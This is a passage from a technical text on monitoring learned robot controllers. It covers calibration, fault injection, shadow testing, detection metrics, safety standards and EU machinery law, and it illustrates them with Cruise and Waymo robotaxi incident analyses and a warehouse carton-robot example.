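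These rates include the person's help, so they do not show how well the robot would work alone. The researchers gave each system a similar number of interventions, but only their own system had a person watching the whole first round. The monitor also learns the habits of whoever takes over, so if novices supply the examples, it will probably ask for help as early as they step in.

Retraining creates a problem for the alarm threshold because the engineers set it using runs of the old policy. Suppose the carton robot uses the progress probe, the monitor that compares the work remaining with an average successful run. The old policy took 20 seconds per pick and the new one takes 16. If the new policy stalls halfway through a pick, the score takes 16 seconds from the start of the pick to reach a limit of 0.3, instead of the 12.8 seconds it would take with the correct average. The probe's progress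 estimates may also be wrong, because retraining changes the network activations they are based on.

Engineers have to refit and recalibrate the monitor every time they update the policy. A 1% bound on false alarms requires 99 successful picks, which take about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. This is practical for weekly updates, but not if the policy changes after every correction.

Whoever sets the alarm limit also has to choose the calibration runs carefully. Suppose they set the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate and, at each update, use only runs that finished without an alarm. Each update then leaves out the highest-scoring 5% of sound runs, which lowers the limit. After ten updates, even if the policy hasn't changed, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of sound runs will be under the limit, and the robot will call for help in the other 40%. To prevent this, the operator needs a "carry on" button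 for alarms that seem false and pose no danger to anyone. If the pick then succeeds, its score belongs in the next calibration set.

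## Testing the monitor and meeting the safety rules

Each time engineers retrain or recalibrate a monitor, somebody has to judge whether it is still good enough to use. That person may be a safety manager or a customer who wrote none of the software. They should ask the supplier for:

- the list of operating assumptions, with the check and the response for each
- test results for each assumption, including the number of trials and every miss
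- results for faults that someone outside the design team chose
- a log from the customer's own site of what the monitor would have done there
- the longest detection delays, next to the time the robot needs to respond
- a demonstration that the robot still stops for people when every learned monitor is off.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires makers, where applicable, to design machines so that users can test the safety functions. Makers must also supply any special equipment needed for these tests.

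### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately making an assumption false and recording what the robot does. Because the testers know exactly when the assumption failed, they can measure the delay as well as the detection rate. For the carton robot, they might try the following:

| Assumptions | What the testers change | Levels to try | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Put film over a lens; delay the images; shift the camera | A quarter, half and all of the lens; 0.1, 0.3 and 1 second; 3, 7 and 20 mm | Halt, recalibrate or use another sensor |
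| Payload | Add weights; fix them to one side; tape two cartons together | 4.8, 5.2 and 7 kg; 5 and 15 cm off centre | Lower the load before the arm swings out |
| Object class | Swap the carton for a sack, an open crate or a carton in a new colour | Objects very like cartons and very unlike them | Refuse the sack and the crate, but take the carton |
| Workspace | Move the shelf; dim the lights; push a dummy into the aisle | 1, 3 and 10 cm; half and no light; 1.6 m/s | Measure again, slow down or stop |

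The test levels lie on both sides of each limit, because a test with only 7 kg cartons would not reveal an alarm that starts at 6 kg instead of 5 kg. Timing also matters, because a lens clouding over is a nuisance before the robot reaches for a carton but dangerous while it holds one above the aisle.

If a technician visits the shelf to set up every faulty pick but never visits before a sound one, the monitor may be reacting to the visit rather than the fault. The technician should therefore make the same visit before some sound picks without changing anything, and the order of faulty and sound picks should be random. Software can inject faults with much less work, for example by replaying a frozen image thousands of times, but this does not test whether a real camera fails in that way.

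Testers also have to check that each alarm has the intended effect on the motors. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and both had known faults. The less faulty one took control and calculated the right commands, but its fault kept it from sending them. The backup never started because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. A test that checked only the calculated commands would have found nothing wrong.

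Rushby's remedy is to check that the result occurs by a deadline, for example that the pumps run at least once an hour. The carton robot's testers could likewise count an injected fault as handled only if the arm stops within the time allowed, regardless of what the monitor logged.

### Faults the designers did not choose

Engineers who write both the checks and the tests tend to think of the same faults for both, as in Bohne and Kisliuk's simulated trials of their farm robot. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to examine a learned component before deployment, using data the developers never had during training.

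For the carton robot, this could mean giving someone from another team two days to break the assumptions without seeing the list. The warehouse staff, the maintenance log and the returns desk are good sources of ideas. The developers should not learn what the faults are until they have frozen the software.

The supplier should then report the two kinds of fault separately. Suppose the monitor detects 57 of 60 faults from the designers' list (95%) and 11 of 20 from the outsider's (55%). The pooled figure of 85% would hide how much worse the monitor does on the outsider's faults. Once the engineers have fixed the nine misses from the outsider's list, those faults belong on the designers' list, and the next round needs new ones. Somebody imagined the outsider's faults too, so the 55% is only a rough guide to how the robot would cope with a fault nobody anticipated.

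### Shadow running

Tests made up mostly of staged faults provide little information about false alarms in normal operation. In *shadow running*, the monitor runs on the real robot during normal shifts, but the robot logs the alarms without acting on them. The existing protections stay on.

Because no alarm interrupts a pick, the engineers can compare every alarm with the outcome. They have to measure the outcome independently of the monitor, such as with a scale under the conveyor or a person who inspects the cartons. They should also finalize the software and the threshold before the test starts. If they change the threshold partway through, they have to restart the count.

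Over five shifts, the carton robot would log 5,000 picks and about 100 failures. Rushby points out that such logs also help developers find conditions they had tested too little, which they can then add to the next round of fault injection.

Five ordinary shifts may not include a sack of rice or a broken lamp, though. A shadow trial also can't show how the work changes once the robot starts acting on its alarms. It is safer to introduce the responses in stages, first having the robot message a person and later letting it skip cartons. I would make one exception to only logging the alarms.

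From the first day, the robot should slow down whenever the monitor detects a person near the arm, because a needless slowdown wastes only seconds.

### Scoring accuracy and speed together

The basic measures are the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the detection delay. The customer needs to know the longest delays as well as the average, because the robot's time budget depends on the longest ones.

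Several papers from 2025 and 2026 combine accuracy and speed in one number. Liu and colleagues, following Römer and colleagues, use *balanced time-weighted accuracy*:

B = ½ [ (1/F) Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + Q/S ]

F is the number of failed runs, S is the number of successful runs, and Q is the number of successful runs without an alarm. The sum covers only the failures that the monitor detected, where tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and Tᵢ is the length of the run. An alarm at the very start of a failed run scores 1 point, while an alarm at the end or a missed failure scores 0.

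Suppose a monitor detects 8 of 10 failures, each 60% of the way through the run, and stays quiet in 90 of 100 successful runs. Each detected failure earns 0.4, so

B = ½ [ (8 × 0.4)/10 + 90/100 ] = ½ (0.32 + 0.90) = 0.61

Ordinary balanced accuracy, which ignores time, would be 0.85. The 0.61 is on an unusual scale, so it may look worse than it is. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run.

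A reader can also use the score, B, to calculate a false-alarm rate that a paper leaves out. Papers often report D, the average time of the first alarm as a share of the run, with misses counted as 1. The share of successful runs with no alarm is then 2B − 1 + D. In the example, D is 0.68, so the formula gives 1.22 − 1 + 0.68 = 0.90, which is the correct share. For ReAP on the OpenVLA policy, B was 0.701 and D was 0.326, which gives a share of about 0.73. About 27% of successful runs therefore set off an alarm, although the target rates averaged 15%.

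An alarm raised before anything has gone wrong still improves the score if the run later fails for some other reason. The score also ignores when the failure becomes irreversible. An alarm 60% of the way through a 20-second pick leaves 8 seconds, which is enough time to deal with a stalled arm, but it comes too late for a carton that fell at 10 seconds. Fault injection avoids both problems because testers can measure the delay from the moment they caused the fault.

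### What sixty clean trials prove

Suppose the testers move the shelf 60 times and the monitor detects every move. A monitor that misses one move in twenty would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing this test. The *rule of three* says that n independent trials without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Sixty such trials support a miss rate below about 5%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 300 trials without a miss, and a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. If the test plan allows one miss, supporting a rate below 5% takes 93 trials instead of 60.

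The trials have to be independent. If the testers moved the shelf to six positions and repeated each one ten times, the monitor might react the same way to all ten repeats at a position. In the worst case, the 60 runs count as only six trials, which are enough to support only the claim that the miss rate is below 39%.

The result also applies only to faults like those in the test. Sixty shelf moves of 3 to 10 cm provide no evidence about a move of 2.1 cm, let alone about sacks or wet cardboard. The rule also works for silent failures. If someone inspects 300 randomly chosen picks that seemed successful and finds nothing wrong, the share of silent failures among such picks is probably below 1%.

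### Why a learned monitor rarely counts as a safety function

A *safety function* is one whose failure could increase the risk to people, such as stopping the arm when someone comes close. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions by *performance level*. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, suggests levels for particular functions, some of which IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists:

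| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Suggested use in ISO 10218 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Usual level for very weak robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Protective stop; limiting the arm to 250 mm/s |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | – |

Besides the probability of failure, engineers have to consider the layout of the circuits, the share of its own faults that the system detects, common-cause failures and how the team developed the software. In a typical level d design with two channels, no single fault may disable the safety function.

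Engineers can calculate the probability for a relay or a safety scanner from the failure rates of its parts. This calculation doesn't cover a neural network's misses, because the network can miss a person while every part works perfectly. If someone enters the arm's path once an hour and a learned monitor misses one person in 1,000, there are 0.001 misses an hour, a thousand times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is loose, because the standard counts equipment failures and not every miss injures someone, but the gap is very large.

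Testing can hardly show that a learned monitor has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the rule of three, that would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 500 years for one robot running 6,000 hours a year, or five years for a fleet of 100. The count starts again whenever the engineers retrain the network. ISO 13849-1 also calls for developers to check the software against a written specification, but much of a learned monitor's specification is a collection of training images.

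### How much to leave to the learned monitor

Usually, certified devices protect people and learned monitors protect the task. On the carton robot, a certified laser scanner, a safety controller and the brakes would stop the arm when someone came too close. The learned monitor could request that the robot slow down, put a carton back or call a person, but it could not cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. Its requests also need limits, because some stops are dangerous.

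There are good reasons to give learned monitors more to do. A scanner detects that something is in the aisle, but it cannot recognise a wet carton or detect a load that sticks out above its beam. A high performance level does not prove that the designers listed the right assumptions, and a scanner that works perfectly but has the wrong distance setting will still let the arm hit someone. Some robots, such as walking robots, also work where fences are impossible and a sudden stop is dangerous, so they need to interpret the scene to stay safe.

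The main argument against relying on a monitor for safety is that the evidence for it is limited. Tests cover only the faults that somebody staged, and a monitor that reads the policy's own network may fail at the same time as the policy. People also adapt to protection by taking more risks. If the warehouse lets staff work closer to the arm because the monitor usually detects them, the monitor replaces some of the protection that distance gave them instead of adding to it.

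The amount of testing needed depends on how much risk reduction the supplier claims. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous load in ten takes about 30 independent trials without a miss. If the monitor's misses are also independent of the scanner's, adding it would cut the remaining risk by a factor of ten for the kinds of load tested. By a similar convention in process plants, engineers may claim at most a factor of ten for a control system that is not built to safety standards. A claim of this size seems reasonable for a learned monitor that adds to the certified devices. Justifying the monitor as a replacement for the scanner would take evidence that nobody can yet collect in a test hall.

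### What the standards advise

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new versions of both parts of ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the load and the surrounding space. A customer needs evidence that both parts are met, because an arm that meets Part 1 may still carry cartons over people. The carton robot's wheeled base falls under a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks.

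The 2011 versions required performance level d and a two-channel design for nearly all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 now suggests a level for each function in an advisory annex, and a designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 2 also requires a safe way to stop normally, for example without releasing the load.

Part 2 now contains the material from ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work beside people. This material includes hand guiding, the separation distance that keeps a moving robot away from people, and limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch them. The limits differ depending on whether the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand pressed against a shelf, or bumps one that can move away.

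In September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its 2006 Machinery Directive. A machine that follows them is now presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. But the Directive expires on 20 January 2027, so a maker who sells robots after that date has to check whether the same presumption applies under the new Regulation.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a US standard for autonomous products that deals mainly with road vehicles, requires developers to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, instead of prescribing particular devices or pass marks. Rushby had argued that such arguments suit new technology better than fixed lists of evidence, which work best where designs change slowly.

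Under UL 4600, developers also define *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For the carton robot, one claim might be that it detects nearly every shelf that has moved by more than 2 cm. Each week, someone could measure 50 shelves and count the moves that the robot had not reported. If it missed more than one a month, the engineers would have to treat the claim as false and correct the robot or the argument, even if no carton had fallen. Picks per hour would not be a safety performance indicator, because a fast robot can still be unsafe.

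### What the law requires of vehicles

Binding rules for automated vehicles specify what must happen when a vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Before a planned limit, such as the end of the motorway, the system must ask the driver to take over, early enough that the car can still stop before the limit if the driver does not respond. Unless there is a severe failure, the car gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally ends in a stop.

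At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 m. The car therefore has to recognise the end of its domain more than half a kilometre ahead.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system in a driverless vehicle to recognise the limits of its domain and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it reaches them. The UN has also worked on a general regulation for automated driving, so a manufacturer has to check which regulation applies on the date of approval.

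### What the law requires of machines

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells machines in the Union. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which covers changes up to July 2026, still gives that date. Machines placed on the market under the old Directive before then may stay on sale.

The carton robot would count as *autonomous mobile machinery*. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in a protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person gives it orders remotely. Makers must also take particular care to keep anything the machine holds from falling, which would include the contents of a wet carton.

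Where relevant, such a machine needs a *supervisory function*, through which a person receives information and alerts from a distance. The rules for it are strict:

- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operating.
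- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

This affects the help requests described earlier, because choosing a grasp and steering the arm are not among the permitted commands. A remote helper who steers the robot may instead count as a driver, in which case the rules for remote-controlled machinery apply. The robot must then stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a regular confirmation signal fails to arrive in time.

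The Regulation also prohibits the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. An alarm threshold that adapts by itself would therefore be hard to justify for a safety function. For safety software in machines with *self-evolving* behaviour, the maker must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

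If a safety function relies on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning, an outside body must take part in the assessment. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale, and a supplier should not assume that such a network is exempt.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the law so that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with risks at work, cautions that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The existing safety requirements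 apply in the meantime.

The same law narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system that only improves efficiency or checks quality does not perform a safety function just because it is inside a machine. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. If the carton robot slowed down for people only when its learned monitor raised an alarm, the monitor would be a safety component even if the manufacturer called it a productivity tool.

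The Machinery Regulation requires the supervisory function to alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that require intervention. No test can establish that it will do so for every unforeseen situation, and no maker can guarantee it. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. A maker who relies on that clause should be able to produce the outsider's list of faults, including those the monitor missed.

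## What deployed robots have shown

Staged faults test a robot only on problems that somebody thought of. Driverless taxis also run into problems nobody anticipated, and their problems are better documented publicly than those of any other deployed robot. Companies in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and must describe the defect and the remedy when they recall a vehicle. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, partly because its cars drive so much. They covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

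In each case, it helps to ask whether the robot failed to notice the problem, chose the wrong response or did not get help in time.

### Cruise: a fallback based on the wrong diagnosis

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Cruise commissioned a legal investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

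| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
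| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was a violated assumption rather than a fault. The car detected the collision at once but misidentified it. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent reported that the car failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about which part of it had hit her and about its own position.

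The software judged the type of impact from the objects it had tracked just before contact. For the last two seconds, it had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently, and near the bumper the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The decision to pull over therefore depended on the tracking that had just failed, which breaks the rule that a fallback must not rely on the failed assumption.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, but a car that does so after running someone over can kill them. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the robot should choose the response that does the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong, which here meant staying still. Cruise changed the software in the 950 cars it recalled to do this. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise said the new software would have kept the car stationary.

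A much cruder check ended the dragging. It detected that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving, and triggered the degraded mode. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 m. Like the residuals described earlier, the check needed no information about what was under the car.

The remote staff connected quickly, but the car had already moved off. A remote operator may need ten seconds or more to understand a scene, so the car would have had to wait perhaps 15 to 20 seconds for useful advice. Koopman recommends a brief wait after any detected collision. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise's designers to make its cars clear the road quickly.

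The people who knew about the dragging also failed to pass it on. According to interview notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, one remote operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood, and another saw the car pulling over. But the remote team described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to reclassify it as major. A bystander called the emergency services. More than six hours after the crash, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues.

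The first video clips the car sent showed the collision but not the car's movement afterwards. A help request should therefore include what the robot has done since the problem began. Koopman cautions that Cruise paid for both reports and that the technical one has many redactions, so they probably show the company in the best possible light.

### Waymo: too many questions at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent for confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already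 jammed.

The cars had detected the problem, and their planned response was right. The help channel failed because it worked only when few cars asked for help at the same time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. A staff member who answered the oldest request first might release a car that was still blocked by others.

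Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights had lost power, and promised to improve its emergency procedures. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that in May 2026 a state regulator asked for more detail on how Waymo protects riders during disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders, and the Commission approved the updated safety plan in August.

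Giving the cars more information reduces the number of questions, so Waymo needs fewer people to answer them. This is a good solution if the agents nearly always confirm what the car was about to do. Before removing a question, a company should examine the cases where the agent disagreed, because a few of those may have prevented a crash. Waymo's account does not include how many requests the cars sent, how long the cars waited or how often agents overruled them, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was safe or whether more staff would have been enough.

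### Driving on into water and closed lanes

Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in 2026, driving on when they should have stopped. This led to several recalls.

On 20 April, an empty self-driving car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing down was too mild a response to the hazard it had detected.

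Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Narrowing the task in this way was much quicker than writing and testing new software. However, it depends on weather controls and maps to predict where the water will be, so it could miss a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

The freeway cases are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. A car that swerves into the next lane to avoid a hazard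 is assuming that the lane is open.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came after another software update, which Waymo had released on 6 November to reduce the problem (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

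On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day. The DMV cited two incidents, one in which three cars entered a construction zone and another in which a car tried to get past the police. It dates the construction-zone incident to 5 November, so it is unclear whether this is the incident that Waymo dates to the 9th. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson points out that both incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events.

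The police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked it. This resembles the semantic anomalies described earlier, because patrol cars and an empty shoulder are both familiar, but together they meant that nobody should pass.

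The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways, except for tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

Waymo's recall reports list 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November. Without the freeway miles driven in each period, these counts can't show whether the June update helped. But the incidents came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. If the cars on each of those days met the same closure, a person or program that noticed the first mistake could have protected the other cars by closing that stretch to the fleet. Similarly, when one warehouse robot finds that a shelf has moved, every robot there should treat the shelf's position as unknown.

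### When the reason for stopping disappears

Another recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

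In an earlier recall, Waymo reported that some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Better software in the car would not prevent every such case, because the remote agent made the mistake in the Austin incident described earlier.

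Cruise's software also lost track of a person who was still there, so a robot should not treat losing sight of someone as evidence that they have left. If a worker steps behind a shelf, the carton robot should stay slow until its sensors can clearly see the space where the worker could be. If they can't, the robot should ask somebody to check, because otherwise it may wait there indefinitely.

### Stopping too often and too rarely

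The table sorts the cases by the kind of mistake and by the step that failed:

| Case | Mistake | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision, 2023 | Moved off when it should have stayed still | Diagnosis, and then the choice of response; help came too late |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Set off too early | Choice of response; in Austin, the remote agent's answer |
| Power cut, 2025 | Waited when it could have gone on | Getting help |
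| Flooded road, April 2026 | Drove on | Choice of response |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Drove on | Noticing |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Drove on | Noticing, choice of response, or both |
| Hidden officer, 2026 | Stopped following the officer's signals | Probably noticing that the officer was still there |

Reducing unnecessary stops can make a robot more likely to miss necessary ones. A company that receives complaints about blocked streets has a reason to make its cars more decisive, and a more decisive car is more likely to enter a closed lane. Nothing in Waymo's reports suggests that its changes after the power cut caused the freeway incidents, but engineers who reduce unnecessary stops should rerun the tests for missed ones.

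Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than this list. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure can be correct even if the freeway ban was justified, because most driving takes place on open roads in ordinary conditions, and entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. But if one such incident in five injured somebody, there would still be a 9% chance of no injuries in eleven incidents. A good average safety record also would not reassure a road worker who relies on the cones to keep traffic out.

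The California State Assembly says automated-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes over 12 months. This count neither supports nor contradicts Waymo's claim without the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

### What does not carry over to warehouses

The robotaxi crash rates don't apply to robot arms or warehouse robots. Miles driven can't be converted into picks, and a taxi doesn't hold a load that could fall on someone. These cases provide no evidence about slipping grasps, torn cartons or force sensors.

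The consequences of stopping also differ. A stopped taxi can block an ambulance, while an arm that stops with its load on a shelf usually delays work by a few minutes. The carton robot's designers can therefore accept many more needless stops than Waymo can.

A warehouse owner also controls the surroundings. The owner can close an aisle in the robots' software before anyone starts work there, whereas Waymo can't decide where road crews put their cones. The owner can also send someone to look at a stopped robot within a minute or two, which is difficult on a freeway.

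Acting on a wrong diagnosis is dangerous for the carton robot too. Suppose its arm meets resistance while reaching into a shelf, and the software attributes this to a carton caught on the edge. Pulling back would free a carton but could drag a trapped hand along the metal. The arm should stop pushing and hold still until the robot has checked for a person. If someone is trapped, a person at the scene should decide which way to move the arm.

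### How often people step in

Published figures on how often robots need human help are hard to compare. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 and reports when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, so nobody was at the wheel to take over. The report also leaves out requests for remote help during commercial rides, and the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would not disclose how many there are.

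Even the number of takeovers depends on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes control more often than a relaxed one, and the number can fall when a company changes its instructions to drivers, even if the car has not improved.

There is no comparable official count of human interventions for warehouse arms, delivery robots or home humanoids, so buyers depend on what suppliers choose to report. Amazon's figures for its packing robot, described at the beginning, cover drops and failed attempts rather than human interventions. Without figures that use the same definition, nobody can tell whether one type of robot needs less help than another, or work out how many robots one person could supervise.

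The definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose the carton robot stops 62 times in a shift of 1,000 picks. It resolves 40 of the stops itself, a remote operator resolves 15, and somebody has to walk over for the other seven. At 20 seconds a pick, the shift contains about 5.6 hours of picking:

| What counts as an intervention | Per 1,000 picks | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop | 62 | 11.2 |
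| Every stop that needs a person | 22 | 4.0 |
| Every visit to the robot | 7 | 1.3 |

A supplier could truthfully report any of these rows. If a remote operator steers a home humanoid for long periods, even a clear count of interventions could mislead, because an hour of continuous control might be recorded as one intervention. The share of working time under human control would be more informative.

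A low intervention rate can also mean that the robot does not notice its failures. The cars in Phoenix that did not recognise the closed ramps would not have requested help there, so a count of requests would have missed those mistakes. A buyer should therefore ask for both the intervention rate and the failure rate that people find when they inspect a random sample of runs the robot reported as successful.
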